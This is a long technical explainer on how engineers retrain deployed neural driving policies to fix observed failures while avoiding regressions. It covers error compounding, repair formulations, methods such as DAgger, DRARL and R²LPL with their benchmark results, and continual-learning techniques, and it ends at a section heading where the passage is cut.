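# Repairing a deployed driving policy without losing its earlier skills, and the cost of checking the repair

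## What it means to repair a deployed driving policy

A driving policy maps what a vehicle senses or knows about its surroundings to a planned path or a control command. A learned policy does this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are close to what the engineers want. A vehicle that runs such a policy on public roads will eventually handle some situation badly. Its engineers can retrain the network on that situation, but the same weights also determine how the vehicle behaves everywhere else, so fixing one failure can worsen its driving in situations it used to handle. Repairing a deployed policy therefore means removing the failure and showing that the vehicle has kept its earlier skills.

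### The policy and its training

Engineers have traditionally split driving among separate modules. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser) measurements into objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that this division gives each module a clear objective and makes its failures fairly easy to interpret, but that a perception module may do well on a detection score that has little to do with good planning. End-to-end systems address this by training the whole chain for the final driving behaviour, though many of them keep internal maps, object lists or similar structure.

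A learned policy may cover the whole chain or only the planning step. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a planning policy. It receives the recent motion of the vehicle and its neighbours, the map and route, the state of the traffic controls and the navigation goal, and it scores a fixed library of candidate trajectories, each a sequence of future positions and headings. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for updates to deployed planners, also leaves out perception and takes the surrounding objects as given. This limits what retraining the planner can fix. If a collision happened because perception missed a traffic cone, the cone will still be missing from the planner's input after retraining.

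Most training starts with imitation learning. Engineers record expert driving, usually by humans, and adjust the network's weights until its output in each recorded state matches what the expert did. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of state and action. Reinforcement learning works without expert actions to copy. The policy drives, normally in a simulator, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the outcome, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that earned higher rewards. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, describes reinforcement learning as more flexible. Guan and colleagues still find imitation more common, because logs of human driving are plentiful, and they see reinforcement learning as mainly useful for teaching a policy to interact with traffic and recover from its own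 errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the use of both methods. The robotaxi operator long relied on manual driving data, and it also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation.

### Why driving is harder to correct than image classification

An update can make a model fail on cases it used to handle, even in image classification, where testing is far simpler. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted "negative flips", images that an old network labels correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They took two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, swapping one network for the other breaks 5.2% of all images without changing the accuracy. Even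 replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 broke about 3%. A driving repair normally starts from the deployed weights rather than random ones, so these rates don't predict how much a repair would break. They do show that a steady or rising average is little guide to which cases an update has lost.

Each action a driving policy takes changes the states that follow, whereas a classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. A vehicle that takes a bend slightly wide ends up nearer the edge of the lane than the human drivers in its training data usually were, and its next action from there is likely to be worse.

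Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step on the states an expert would visit, and a drive lasts T steps. The chance of a first error during the drive is at most Tε. That error may put the vehicle in a state that the training data never covered, so in the worst case every remaining step, up to T of them, also goes wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps. If ε is one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes per drive is 0.02 when one error does not lead to others, but the bound with compounding is 4.

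Training the policy on the states it reaches itself can help. If ε is its error rate on those states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u depends on the situation. Drifting on an empty road adds little cost, since an expert could recover within a few steps, but drifting beside a lorry may cause the whole drive to fail.

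The T²ε result counts each action as right or wrong. That suits a choice from a list but not a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, where a learned policy almost never matches the expert's number exactly. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error during execution can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the physical system damps out disturbances and the expert is smooth and deterministic, and it applies to every method that learns only from expert recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. The proof uses constructed worst cases, so it does not measure how fast errors grow in cars. The paper also identifies ways to avoid the problem, including policies that commit to several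 actions at a time and expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path.

In a rollout, the policy drives and its own actions determine which states it meets next. Because of this feedback, a repair that slightly changes the car's path at one moment alters every later state. A patch for a motorway merge can cause a failure half a minute later at an exit that nobody had considered. Gong and colleagues point out that every update changes the states the policy will visit and may expose new mistakes there, so the list of failures does not stay fixed.

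### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares planned paths with recorded human driving, without letting the policy's actions change the scene. A common score is the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but every plan starts from a state that the human driver reached, so they cannot show whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes. They can also give good driving a poor score because, as Guan and colleagues note, a recorded path is one driver's choice under one history of events, and another path might have been just as safe.

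In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its errors affect what happens next. In non-reactive simulation, other road users replay their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does, while in reactive simulation they respond to it. Company documents do not always follow this usage. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses "open-loop" for simulated traffic that ignores the vehicle, which is called non-reactive simulation here. The choice of test can determine whether a repair looks successful. Li and colleagues found updates that would have been approved on their open-loop scores but drove worse in closed loop.

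### Repairs, regressions and the deployed checkpoint

Engineers need a fixed baseline to judge an update, and the natural choice is the deployed checkpoint, the exact set of weights now in service. They run it and the updated policy on the same scenarios and compare the results case by case. A scenario counts as a repair if the deployed checkpoint fails it and the updated policy passes it, and as a regression if the reverse happens. "Repair" can also mean the update itself.

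Anyone repairing a driving policy must also decide what counts as a pass. Li and colleagues require that, during a 20-second simulation, the vehicle causes no collision, stays on the drivable area, keeps to the permitted direction and makes a minimum amount of progress. Without the progress requirement, a policy could pass by keeping the vehicle still.

Retention is the extent to which an updated policy still does what the deployed checkpoint did correctly. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of a neural network's earlier abilities caused by training on new data. A policy can also regress less severely, keeping nearly all its skills but failing a handful of scenarios it used to pass.

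### The repair problem as a formula

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) formulated this aim as a mathematical problem in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. Earlier work on controllers had looked for a repair that succeeds from every starting state. Such a controller may not exist, because weights that improve behavior from one starting state can worsen it from another. In their example, a healthcare robot must reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm but loiters whenever it starts from the kitchen. Fixing this may stop the robot from reaching the bed in time from the living room. Lu and colleagues instead aim to repair the behavior from as many starting states as possible with no regressions.

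Write π for the policy in service, π′ for the updated policy and s₀ for a starting state. A score ρ(s₀, π), the robustness, measures how well the rollout from s₀ fulfils the task: zero or more means success, and a negative value means failure. If the task is to stay at least 2 metres behind the vehicle ahead, for instance, the robustness could be the smallest gap during the run minus 2. The policy in service thereby divides the starting states into a successful set S(π) and a failed set F(π). The problem is then:

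Maximise over π′: ∫ 1[ρ(s₀, π′) ≥ 0] ds₀, taken over all s₀ in F(π)

Subject to: S(π) ⊆ S(π′)

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral measures how much of the failed set now succeeds. For a finite list of scenarios, it becomes the number of repairs. The constraint requires that every starting state that succeeded before must still succeed. The unchanged policy always meets this constraint, so an admissible answer always exists. The open question is how much of the failed set a changed policy can repair while also meeting it.

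A deployed checkpoint might pass 950 of 1,000 scenarios. A patch might then fix 30 of the 50 failures but break 10 scenarios that used to pass.

| | Updated policy passes | Updated policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed checkpoint passes | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Deployed checkpoint fails | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The pass rate rises from 95.0% to 97.0%, but the patch violates the constraint because 10 members of S(π) are missing from S(π′). A patch that fixed 5 scenarios and broke none would satisfy the constraint, with a pass rate of only 95.5%. A patch that fixed 20 and broke none would also reach 97.0%, so the pass rate alone is not enough to tell whether a patch is acceptable.

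It is debatable whether a fleet operator should want so strict a rule, because it gives every scenario equal weight. If the 30 repairs prevented collisions with pedestrians and the 10 regressions were failures to make progress on empty streets, many engineers would accept the patch. For image classifiers, Yan and colleagues trade repairs off against regressions. They add a weighted penalty to the training objective that pulls the new network towards the old one, most strongly where the old one was right. The advantage of a hard constraint is that nobody has to decide how many old dangers a patch must remove to justify adding a new one.

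The rule is lax about safety margins. A rollout whose smallest gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks from 5 metres to 2.1 still counts as a success, so margins can shrink without counting as a regression. The formula also assumes that the starting state and the policy together determine the outcome. On a road, other drivers' choices vary, so the same start can lead to success in one run and failure in another. "Previously successful" then becomes a matter of probability, which engineers can only estimate from repeated runs.

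### Remedies that leave the weights alone

An operator can also respond to a failure by overriding the policy at run time. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. NVIDIA sells driving software with a similar design, in which a safety-certified perception and planning system runs beside a learned end-to-end one. An override can take effect without retraining, so it leaves the network's weights, and whatever skills they hold, unchanged.

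Lu and colleagues object that this approach leaves the error in the network, so it comes back wherever someone uses the same network without the patch. An override also works only if it detects the danger and has a safer action available. Stopping hard in a live traffic lane may avoid one collision but leave the vehicle in a state that the policy has rarely encountered. An override can therefore cause regressions of its own, and it needs closed-loop testing too. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, so that layer may also need repair one day.

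The other alternative is to narrow the operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. Hawkins advises in the University of York guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* that further restrictions may be necessary where developers cannot demonstrate enough safety within the existing limits. The vehicle must then be able to detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions and reach a safe state. Detection is easy when the limit is a class of road on a map, but much harder when it is a condition such as a construction zone, which can appear overnight.

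A narrower driving domain raises the pass rate by removing scenarios from the test. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 scenarios above take place on freeways, including 40 of the 50 failures. A vehicle that stays off freeways passes 790 of the remaining 800, or 98.75%, with no change to its weights. It no longer drives the 160 freeway scenarios that it handled correctly, and it would still fail the other 40 if it returned to freeways.

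CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports a restriction of this kind from November 2026. The state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways until the company shows that its corrective action works and that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also temporarily restricted its freeway service in its other markets.

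## Turning an observed failure into something the policy can learn

Engineers who retrain a policy usually start from a recording that ends in a crash, a near miss or a disengagement (when a human driver takes over from the automated system). The recording shows what the vehicle did, but training also requires a corrective target, which is the action or path the policy should have produced in a state connected with the failure. Before choosing a target, the engineers have to establish that the policy caused the failure and find the decision where it began.

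### Whether the policy was at fault

A safety driver may take over because the policy planned badly, because the perception system missed an object, or for a reason unrelated to the software. Training the planner on a takeover it did not cause changes weights that were not at fault, which risks regressions without fixing the failure.

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort disengagements by cause before training on any of them. They analysed 2,843 disengagements of test vehicles in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their filter is based on the assumption that a policy tends to fail when another road user does something absent from the policy's training. A generative model, trained on traffic the policy met in the past, predicts where each road user could be one second later. The software draws 1,000 such predictions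 and fits a probability distribution to them. The behaviour counts as out of distribution if the position the road user actually reached has a probability below 0.01%.

DRARL works back from the takeover to find each road user's first out-of-distribution behaviour, which it treats as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it labels the takeover "casual" and does not change the policy.

To test the filter on casual takeovers, the researchers sampled 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as if a driver had intervened. The filter correctly found no cause in 2,221 of them, or 92.5%. To test it on failures outside the policy, they put rubbish in the vehicle's path and had a second planner, which could recognise the rubbish, stand in for the human driver and stop. The filter was right in 568 of 600 of these frames, or 94.7%. When the researchers counted only road users within 20 metres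 as possible causes, the errors on casual frames fell from 179 to 7.

Both tests used constructed takeovers and measured how often the filter wrongly attributes a takeover to the policy. For genuine policy failures, the paper gives examples of correctly traced causes but no detection rate. The definition also misses policy failures in which no other road user does anything unusual. For example, if a policy takes an empty bend too wide and the driver grabs the wheel, DRARL would classify the takeover as casual.

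### Which moment to correct

The last frame before a crash is usually a poor one to correct. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop. Half a second before it hits a stationary obstacle, it is 7.5 metres away, and full braking still leaves an impact speed of about 10 m/s. Teaching the policy to brake at that point makes the crash milder, but preventing it requires changing an earlier decision, such as keeping up speed towards a blocked lane.

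DRARL's experiments show that the choice of starting moment matters. Zhou and colleagues retrained their policy by reinforcement learning in simulations built around the traced cause, using fewer than 5% of the cases. The policy then passed 82% of tests in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 81% of tests in which a vehicle cut in. A policy trained on plain replays of the recordings passed 55% and 58%. When the researchers picked the starting moment at random, the pass rates were 49% and 50%, and the vehicle got stuck in 39% of the crossing tests. When they used fixed starting moments, starting at the takeover brought almost no improvement, and starting earlier did not always help.

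Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, estimate a "point of no return", the latest state from which at least one candidate plan avoids the crash. They simulate each plan a short way ahead with a simple vehicle model, assuming that other road users do not react. They first applied this check to an existing source of targets, a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite that reads exact positions from the simulator. For about 30% of the states leading up to a collision, the expert's plan still ended in a collision. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and responds to danger mainly by braking, which fails when only a swerve would help.

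The expert could therefore shift its path sideways and, inside junctions, slow to a half or a quarter of its speed instead of stopping. The policy was trained on states before the takeover as well as on the expert's recovery afterwards. It succeeded on 73.51% of routes in Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, compared with 68.04% when trained without the states before the takeover.

The estimated point of no return is approximate. A state that looks unrecoverable may still be recoverable, because another driver may brake or swerve or because the list of candidates may omit a safe plan. Another driver's braking or swerving may also cause a plan that looks safe to fail.

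### Asking an expert about the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues devised DAgger (dataset aggregation), the classic way to obtain training targets for states that a policy reaches by its own mistakes. An expert first drives, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each state the policy visits with the correct action. Engineers add these labels to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the version that did best in validation.

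One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a small image of the game. When it learned only from laps driven by a human, more laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were similar and seldom showed how to recover. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled states per cycle, the kart stopped falling off after 15 cycles. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the data had no examples of getting free.

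DAgger needs an expert who can supply the right action for any state, which Gong and colleagues consider too expensive for driving on a large scale. Software experts such as PDM-Lite cost less, but they can react to things that the policy cannot see. Zhong and colleagues prevented their expert from seeing road users outside the policy's field of view. They also discarded labels from before a crash if the road user responsible was still out of view, because the policy could not have learned to respond to a road user it could not see.

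These restrictions made the expert worse at driving but apparently better for training a policy. The expert succeeded on 81.81% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 92.27% for PDM-Lite. The policy trained with it succeeded on 73.51%, compared with 66.66% for a policy trained with PDM-Lite. The takeover rules also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the expert.

### Learning from a safety controller

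Some vehicles have an onboard safety layer that substitutes its own action each time it overrides the policy. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) use these substitute actions as training data in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*. At every step, their safety controller uses a simplified model of the vehicle's motion to check whether the vehicle could still stay safe for a fixed number of further steps after the policy's proposed action. The controller replaces the action only if it fails this check.

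A simple repair is to run the policy and a safety controller together, record each state with the action the vehicle finally took, fine-tune the policy on these records, and repeat until the controller no longer intervenes. This requires access to the weights but not to the original training data. But safety controllers tend to be conservative, and a policy that copies one also picks up its slow or jerky driving.

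The paper bounds this loss for a run of H steps in which each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. One term of the bound grows with H², and the researchers conclude that the loss from repeated interventions can grow quadratically. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. If the controller intervenes in a fraction ε₁ of runs, the remaining runs are unchanged and no run can lose more than H, so the average loss is at most ε₁H.

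Their second algorithm searches for safe demonstrations that stay as close as possible to the original policy. Write π₀ for the original policy, π for the repaired one and x for the state at each step, and let φ(x) be positive when a state is unsafe. The search is then:

Minimise: the sum over all steps of ½‖π₀(x) − π(x)‖²

Subject to: φ(x) ≤ 0 at every step

The objective depends on the network's weights, but the safety condition applies to the vehicle's states, so Zhou and colleagues adjust the trajectories first and the weights afterwards. They start with safe trajectories from the simple repair. An optimiser then makes small changes to the states and actions to bring the driving closer to the original policy's choices, within the limits of the vehicle model and the safety condition. The policy trains on the adjusted trajectories, the simple repair removes any new interventions, and the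 loop repeats until the deviation from the original policy stops shrinking.

Both repairs were tested in CARLA on a policy that had learned to drive at 8 m/s and stay in the middle of its lane. When the car crossed a frictionless patch placed in a roundabout, it slid out of its lane and did not return.

| | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
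| Original policy, no slippery patch | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original policy, slippery patch | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Repair closest to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

Both repairs brought the car back into its lane without help from the controller, but the simple one slowed it to 2.4 m/s on the way. The researchers then removed the patch and drove the roundabout again. The simple repair had taught the car to steer inwards at that spot, so on the normal surface the car crossed the inner lane boundary, which it had not done before the repair. The car stayed in its lane with the repair closest to the original policy.

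The evidence comes from a single roundabout with no other traffic. The controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its safety problem, but the car needed a command every 0.03 seconds, so the controller was far too slow to protect a moving vehicle. It could still generate corrections in a simulator.

### A teacher that needs no rendered images

When a policy drives from camera images, the simulator has to render a new view for every state it reaches. Reinforcement learning may need millions of runs, so training such a policy this way takes a great deal of computation. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by training a separate teacher on maps and the outlines of nearby road users, without images. The camera-based student then drives in a rendered simulator. At each state the student visits, the software places the teacher in the same situation, lets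 it drive on for a few steps and uses its path as the student's target.

They repaired two existing models this way, LTFv6 and VaVAM, on 1,669 reconstructed real scenes and tested them on 441 others. Their scene score gives full marks for completing 80% of the route, and zero for an at-fault collision, leaving the road or straying more than 4 metres from the recorded path. LTFv6's score rose from 26.5% to 41.8% and VaVAM's from 3.9% to 37.1%. Fine-tuning LTFv6 instead on human recordings of the training scenes lowered its score to 12.8%, although its plans then matched the human paths more closely than those of any other version.

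After the repair, LTFv6 caused a collision in 23.4% of scenes, up from 10.2%. Da Col and colleagues explain that the repaired model drives further, so the distance between collisions is about the same as before. In some of these scenes, the original model may have left the road before reaching the traffic that the repaired model hit. The collision rate alone therefore cannot show how many scenes the model handled before the update and now fails.

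The saving was measured on simpler students that need no images, for which reinforcement learning could run to completion. Learning from the teacher took 6,800 runs to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning on the student itself took 6.2 million. For VaVAM, rendering and driving took up 96% of each training cycle, and labelling the states took only a few seconds.

The teacher limits what the student can learn. In the rendered simulator, the teacher's paths scored 64.8%, so even a perfect copy would fail many scenes. As in the CARLA experiments, the best driver was not the best teacher. Two teachers with a built-in memory scored over 97% in the image-free tests, against 93.3% for the one the researchers chose. Their students kept 66% and 56% of the teachers' distance between infractions, while the chosen teacher's student kept 90%. A teacher that relies on memory has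 no history to draw on when the software places it in a student's situation.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to follow routes. For a training target, the software uses plain geometry to compute a smooth path from the vehicle's position back to the centre of its route. It gives no target if the vehicle is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off course, or if every path back would need a sideways acceleration above 4 m/s².

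On 433 held-out scenes, the average score rose from 0.377 to 0.907 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the rise came from earlier training on human logs, which taught openpilot to use a route and raised the score to 0.766. Corrections on the policy's own rollouts added about 0.14. The number of scenes with an at-fault front collision stayed at 15, as one would expect when the teacher's corrections never include slowing down.

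### How R²LPL builds its targets

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong et al.) proposes rollout-retrieval lifelong policy learning (R²LPL), which works without an expert to query or a separate teacher. The method searches the planner's library of 4,096 candidate paths, each 4 seconds long, for a better path than the one the planner chose.

Each round begins with rollouts. The current planner drives the benchmark's scenarios in non-reactive simulation, and three detectors mark the events worth studying:

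- Failure means a collision or leaving the road.
- Risk means that the time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes course, falls below 1 second.
- Conflict means that the planner behaves unlike the human in the log, for instance by moving off while the human waits or by falling more than 3 metres behind.

For a failure, the software keeps the 40 steps leading up to it, which cover 4 seconds at 0.1 seconds per step. It discards everything after the failure. For a risk, it also keeps the 10 steps before the event. A fixed window is cruder than DRARL's search for a cause, because it may include states from before anything had gone wrong and states in which failure was already unavoidable.

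For each state in the window, the software tests whether recovery is possible. It selects up to 1,024 paths that lie within 6 metres of the route and 60 degrees of its direction, then uses a set of rules to score them for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort. If no path scores above zero, the software discards the state. Otherwise it stores up to 256 of the best paths as targets.

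The choice among the surviving paths depends on how far the vehicle has strayed from the human's logged position. Close to the log, the human's next move is a good guide. Several metres away it may be useless or dangerous, since the human was never in that position. Gong and colleagues therefore sort states into three classes and compute a target score y for each path:

y = w₁ × rule score + w₂ × agreement with the route + w₃ × agreement with the human

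| Class of state | Limits | w₁ (rules) | w₂ (route) | w₃ (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the log | Within 1 m, 15° and 2 m/s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Recoverable | Within 5 m and 45° | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Far from the log | Beyond those limits | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Suppose the human in the log waited behind a stopped van. A path that waits might score 0.7 for rules, 0.8 for the route and 0.9 for agreement with the human, while a path that passes the van might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Near the logged trajectory, waiting has the higher overall score, 0.87 to 0.50. In a recoverable state, passing scores higher, at about 0.88 to 0.74. The agreement score drops as much for getting ahead of the human as for lagging behind, so the planner can also learn to wait.

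The planner then trains on the new targets together with older material:

Total loss = new corrections + 1.0 × stored corrections + 0.25 × stored responses + 0.25 × human driving

The terms for new corrections, stored corrections and human driving use the same loss on different data. The main part of this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the planner gives to the best path among the stored candidates. A smaller part, weighted 0.1, penalises differences between the planner's preferences and the target scores across those candidates. The term for stored responses uses a form of distillation to keep the planner's outputs on stored examples close to their earlier values. The memory holds at most 4,096 examples, and each round trains for 20 passes through the data. The updated planner then drives the scenarios again to start the next round.

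### Five rounds on Test14-hard

The main test used Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, which builds its simulations from real driving logs. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Round | Total score | Collisions | Time to collision | On the road | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.67 | 75.55 | 64.76 | 90.81 | 88.24 | 94.81 |
| 1 | 71.64 | 91.36 | 84.92 | 95.95 | 90.81 | 74.68 |
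| 2 | 78.63 | 91.54 | 82.72 | 95.59 | 89.34 | 87.78 |
| 3 | 80.70 | 94.85 | 84.56 | 95.22 | 90.44 | 88.87 |
| 4 | 83.00 | 94.49 | 85.66 | 97.43 | 92.28 | 90.16 |
| 5 | 83.52 | 93.20 | 85.29 | 97.43 | 91.54 | 91.80 |

The first round removed many collisions but made the planner much more timid. The total score rose by 11 points, even though the progress score fell from 94.81 to 74.68. Later rounds recovered most of the lost progress, but after five rounds the progress score was still 3 points below where it started.

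Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human logs of the same scenarios | 60.79 | – | – | – | – |
| Targets tied to the human log | 66.36 | 67.34 | 66.62 | 65.57 | 63.58 |
| R²LPL's corrections without retention | 71.29 | 75.37 | 76.12 | 79.51 | 76.17 |
| R²LPL without human driving mixed in | 72.44 | 78.34 | 80.89 | 83.18 | 82.64 |
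| Full R²LPL | 71.64 | 78.63 | 80.70 | 83.00 | 83.52 |

Most of the early gain comes from the choice of targets. In round 1, R²LPL's corrections did almost as well without the memory as with it, and both beat targets that pull the vehicle back towards the human's path. The memory mattered later. Without it, the score dropped from 79.51 to 76.17 in the last round, which the researchers attribute to forgetting earlier corrections. Mixing in human driving made little difference. The tables don't include confidence intervals, so the 0.88-point gap in round 5 may be noise.

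### Training and testing on the same scenarios

Gong and colleagues ran the rollouts and weight updates for each nuPlan benchmark on that benchmark's own scenarios. On Test14-hard, they used the same 272 scenarios to collect mistakes and corrections and to compute the final score. The score rose from 60.67 to 83.52, which shows that the method can fix failures it has trained on. That is useful to an operator who wants a patch to fix a recorded failure, but it does not show how the planner would handle a similar situation on another street.

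The researchers argue that the planner did not simply memorise the scenarios, because training on human driving logs from those scenarios raised its score by only 0.12 points. This makes memorised human driving an unlikely explanation, but the planner may still have memorised the corrections, since it was trained on them in the same scenes later used to test it. The rules that selected the corrections also largely overlap with the benchmark's score, since both assess safety, progress and comfort.

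The results in reactive simulation are more encouraging. The same checkpoint's score rose from 65.25 to 78.38, although it had trained only with traffic that replayed its recorded paths. The corrections therefore still helped when other vehicles behaved differently. The test used the training scenarios, however, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would perform in unfamiliar places.

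The overlap also weakens the comparison with other planners. R²LPL had the highest score on Test14-hard among the learned planners in the paper, but the training methods listed for the others include no practice on the test scenarios. The paper reports 86.54 as the best result within ten rounds, slightly above the 85.96 for a replay of the human drivers. Choosing the best round by its score on the same scenarios inflates that number further.

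A fairer experiment would repair the planner on Val14, another nuPlan benchmark with 1,118 scenarios, and score it on Test14-hard after removing any scenes the two share. Work on other policies suggests that corrections can improve driving in scenes not used for training. OPTED's gains were measured on such scenes, as were those of Gao and colleagues, though they used their 433 test scenes to choose between versions of the method. Zhong and colleagues raised success on unfamiliar CARLA scenarios from 55% to 66%, while the driving score on familiar ones fell from 82.6 to 80.2. These results can't replace a test of R²LPL itself, because the targets and policies differ.

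Applying R²LPL to a driverless fleet would raise a further problem, because the conflict detector and the near-log class both depend on the recording of a human driver that comes with each nuPlan scenario. When a driverless car fails, the log contains the failing policy's drive instead. Engineers would have to find a human example elsewhere or rely on the rule score and the route alone. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the method already depends on how well the rules judge a path and on whether the library contains a suitable one.

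### Regressions in individual scenarios

Gong and colleagues report averages for the total score and its components, but not a count of regressions, which Li and colleagues give for their own planner updates.

The averages still set a lower limit on the number of scenarios that got worse. If all 272 scenarios count equally, one scenario can change a component's average by at most 0.37 points. After five rounds, the average progress score was 3.01 points lower than with the original planner, so the planner made less progress in at least nine scenarios. Between rounds 3 and 5, the total score rose by 2.82 points, but the collision score fell by 1.65, so collision results got worse in at least five scenarios.

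Not every such change is a regression, since a car that now waits for a pedestrian loses progress for a good reason. But the true number of worsened scenarios could be much higher than these limits, because gains in some scenarios cancel losses in others. Gong and colleagues have published their code, so anyone who reruns the experiment could save each scenario's result and count the regressions directly.

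## Keeping old skills while the weights change

Ordinary training on corrective targets does nothing to prevent damage to the policy's other driving skills. Continual learning, the study of training one network on a sequence of tasks, offers several ways to limit this damage. Each method keeps something fixed while the weights change: a sample of old examples, the network's old outputs, its most important weights, certain directions in weight space, or most of the network.

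### Why a correction disturbs other behaviour

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Write g_new for the gradient of the loss on the corrections, and g_old for the gradient of the loss on earlier driving. A training step of size η changes the weights θ by −η g_new, the direction that lowers the new loss fastest. For a small step, the old loss changes by:

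L_old(θ − η g_new) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η (g_new · g_old)

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. The correction also improves the old driving if the sum is positive, and makes it worse if the sum is negative.

Suppose a network has two weights, where g_new is (3, 4), g_old is (1, −2) and η is 0.01. The dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, so the old loss rises by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The new loss falls by 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25.

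Engineers can avoid the rise by removing the part of the step that conflicts with the old gradient:

g′ = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old = (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2)

The dot product of (4, 2) and (1, −2) is zero, so this projected step leaves the old loss unchanged. The new loss now falls by 0.01 × (12 + 8) = 0.20, a fifth less than without the projection.

A repair can start causing regressions in some old scenarios while the average old loss stays flat. If training on the old data ran until the loss stopped falling, the average old gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change in the average loss. The gradients of individual scenarios can still be large and cancel out. When they add up to zero, any small step that improves some scenarios must worsen others.

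The average rises too once the weights have moved far enough. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, approximate the rise for a total change Δ as:

L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to each weight and each pair of weights. Doubling the movement of a weight quadruples the increase in the old loss. Moving a weight with a sensitivity of 10 by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.05, while moving one with a sensitivity of 0.1 by the same amount raises it by 0.0005.

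In the table below, f(x) is the network's output for input x, θ* stands for the deployed weights, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

| Held fixed | Method | Change to training | Stored material | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old examples | Replay | Add λ × loss on stored examples | Old inputs and targets | Training on more examples |
| Old outputs | Distillation, dark experience replay | Add λ × ‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖² | The old network, or old inputs with its outputs | Extra passes through the network |
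| Important weights | Elastic weight consolidation | Add (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² | Old weights and one importance value for each | One pass over old data to estimate importance |
| Gradient directions | Projection | Replace g_new with g′ when the gradients conflict | Old examples or their gradients | A second gradient at most steps |
| Most of the network | Adapters, LoRA | Train only a small added part | Original weights and the added part | Usually less than full training |

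### Replaying old examples

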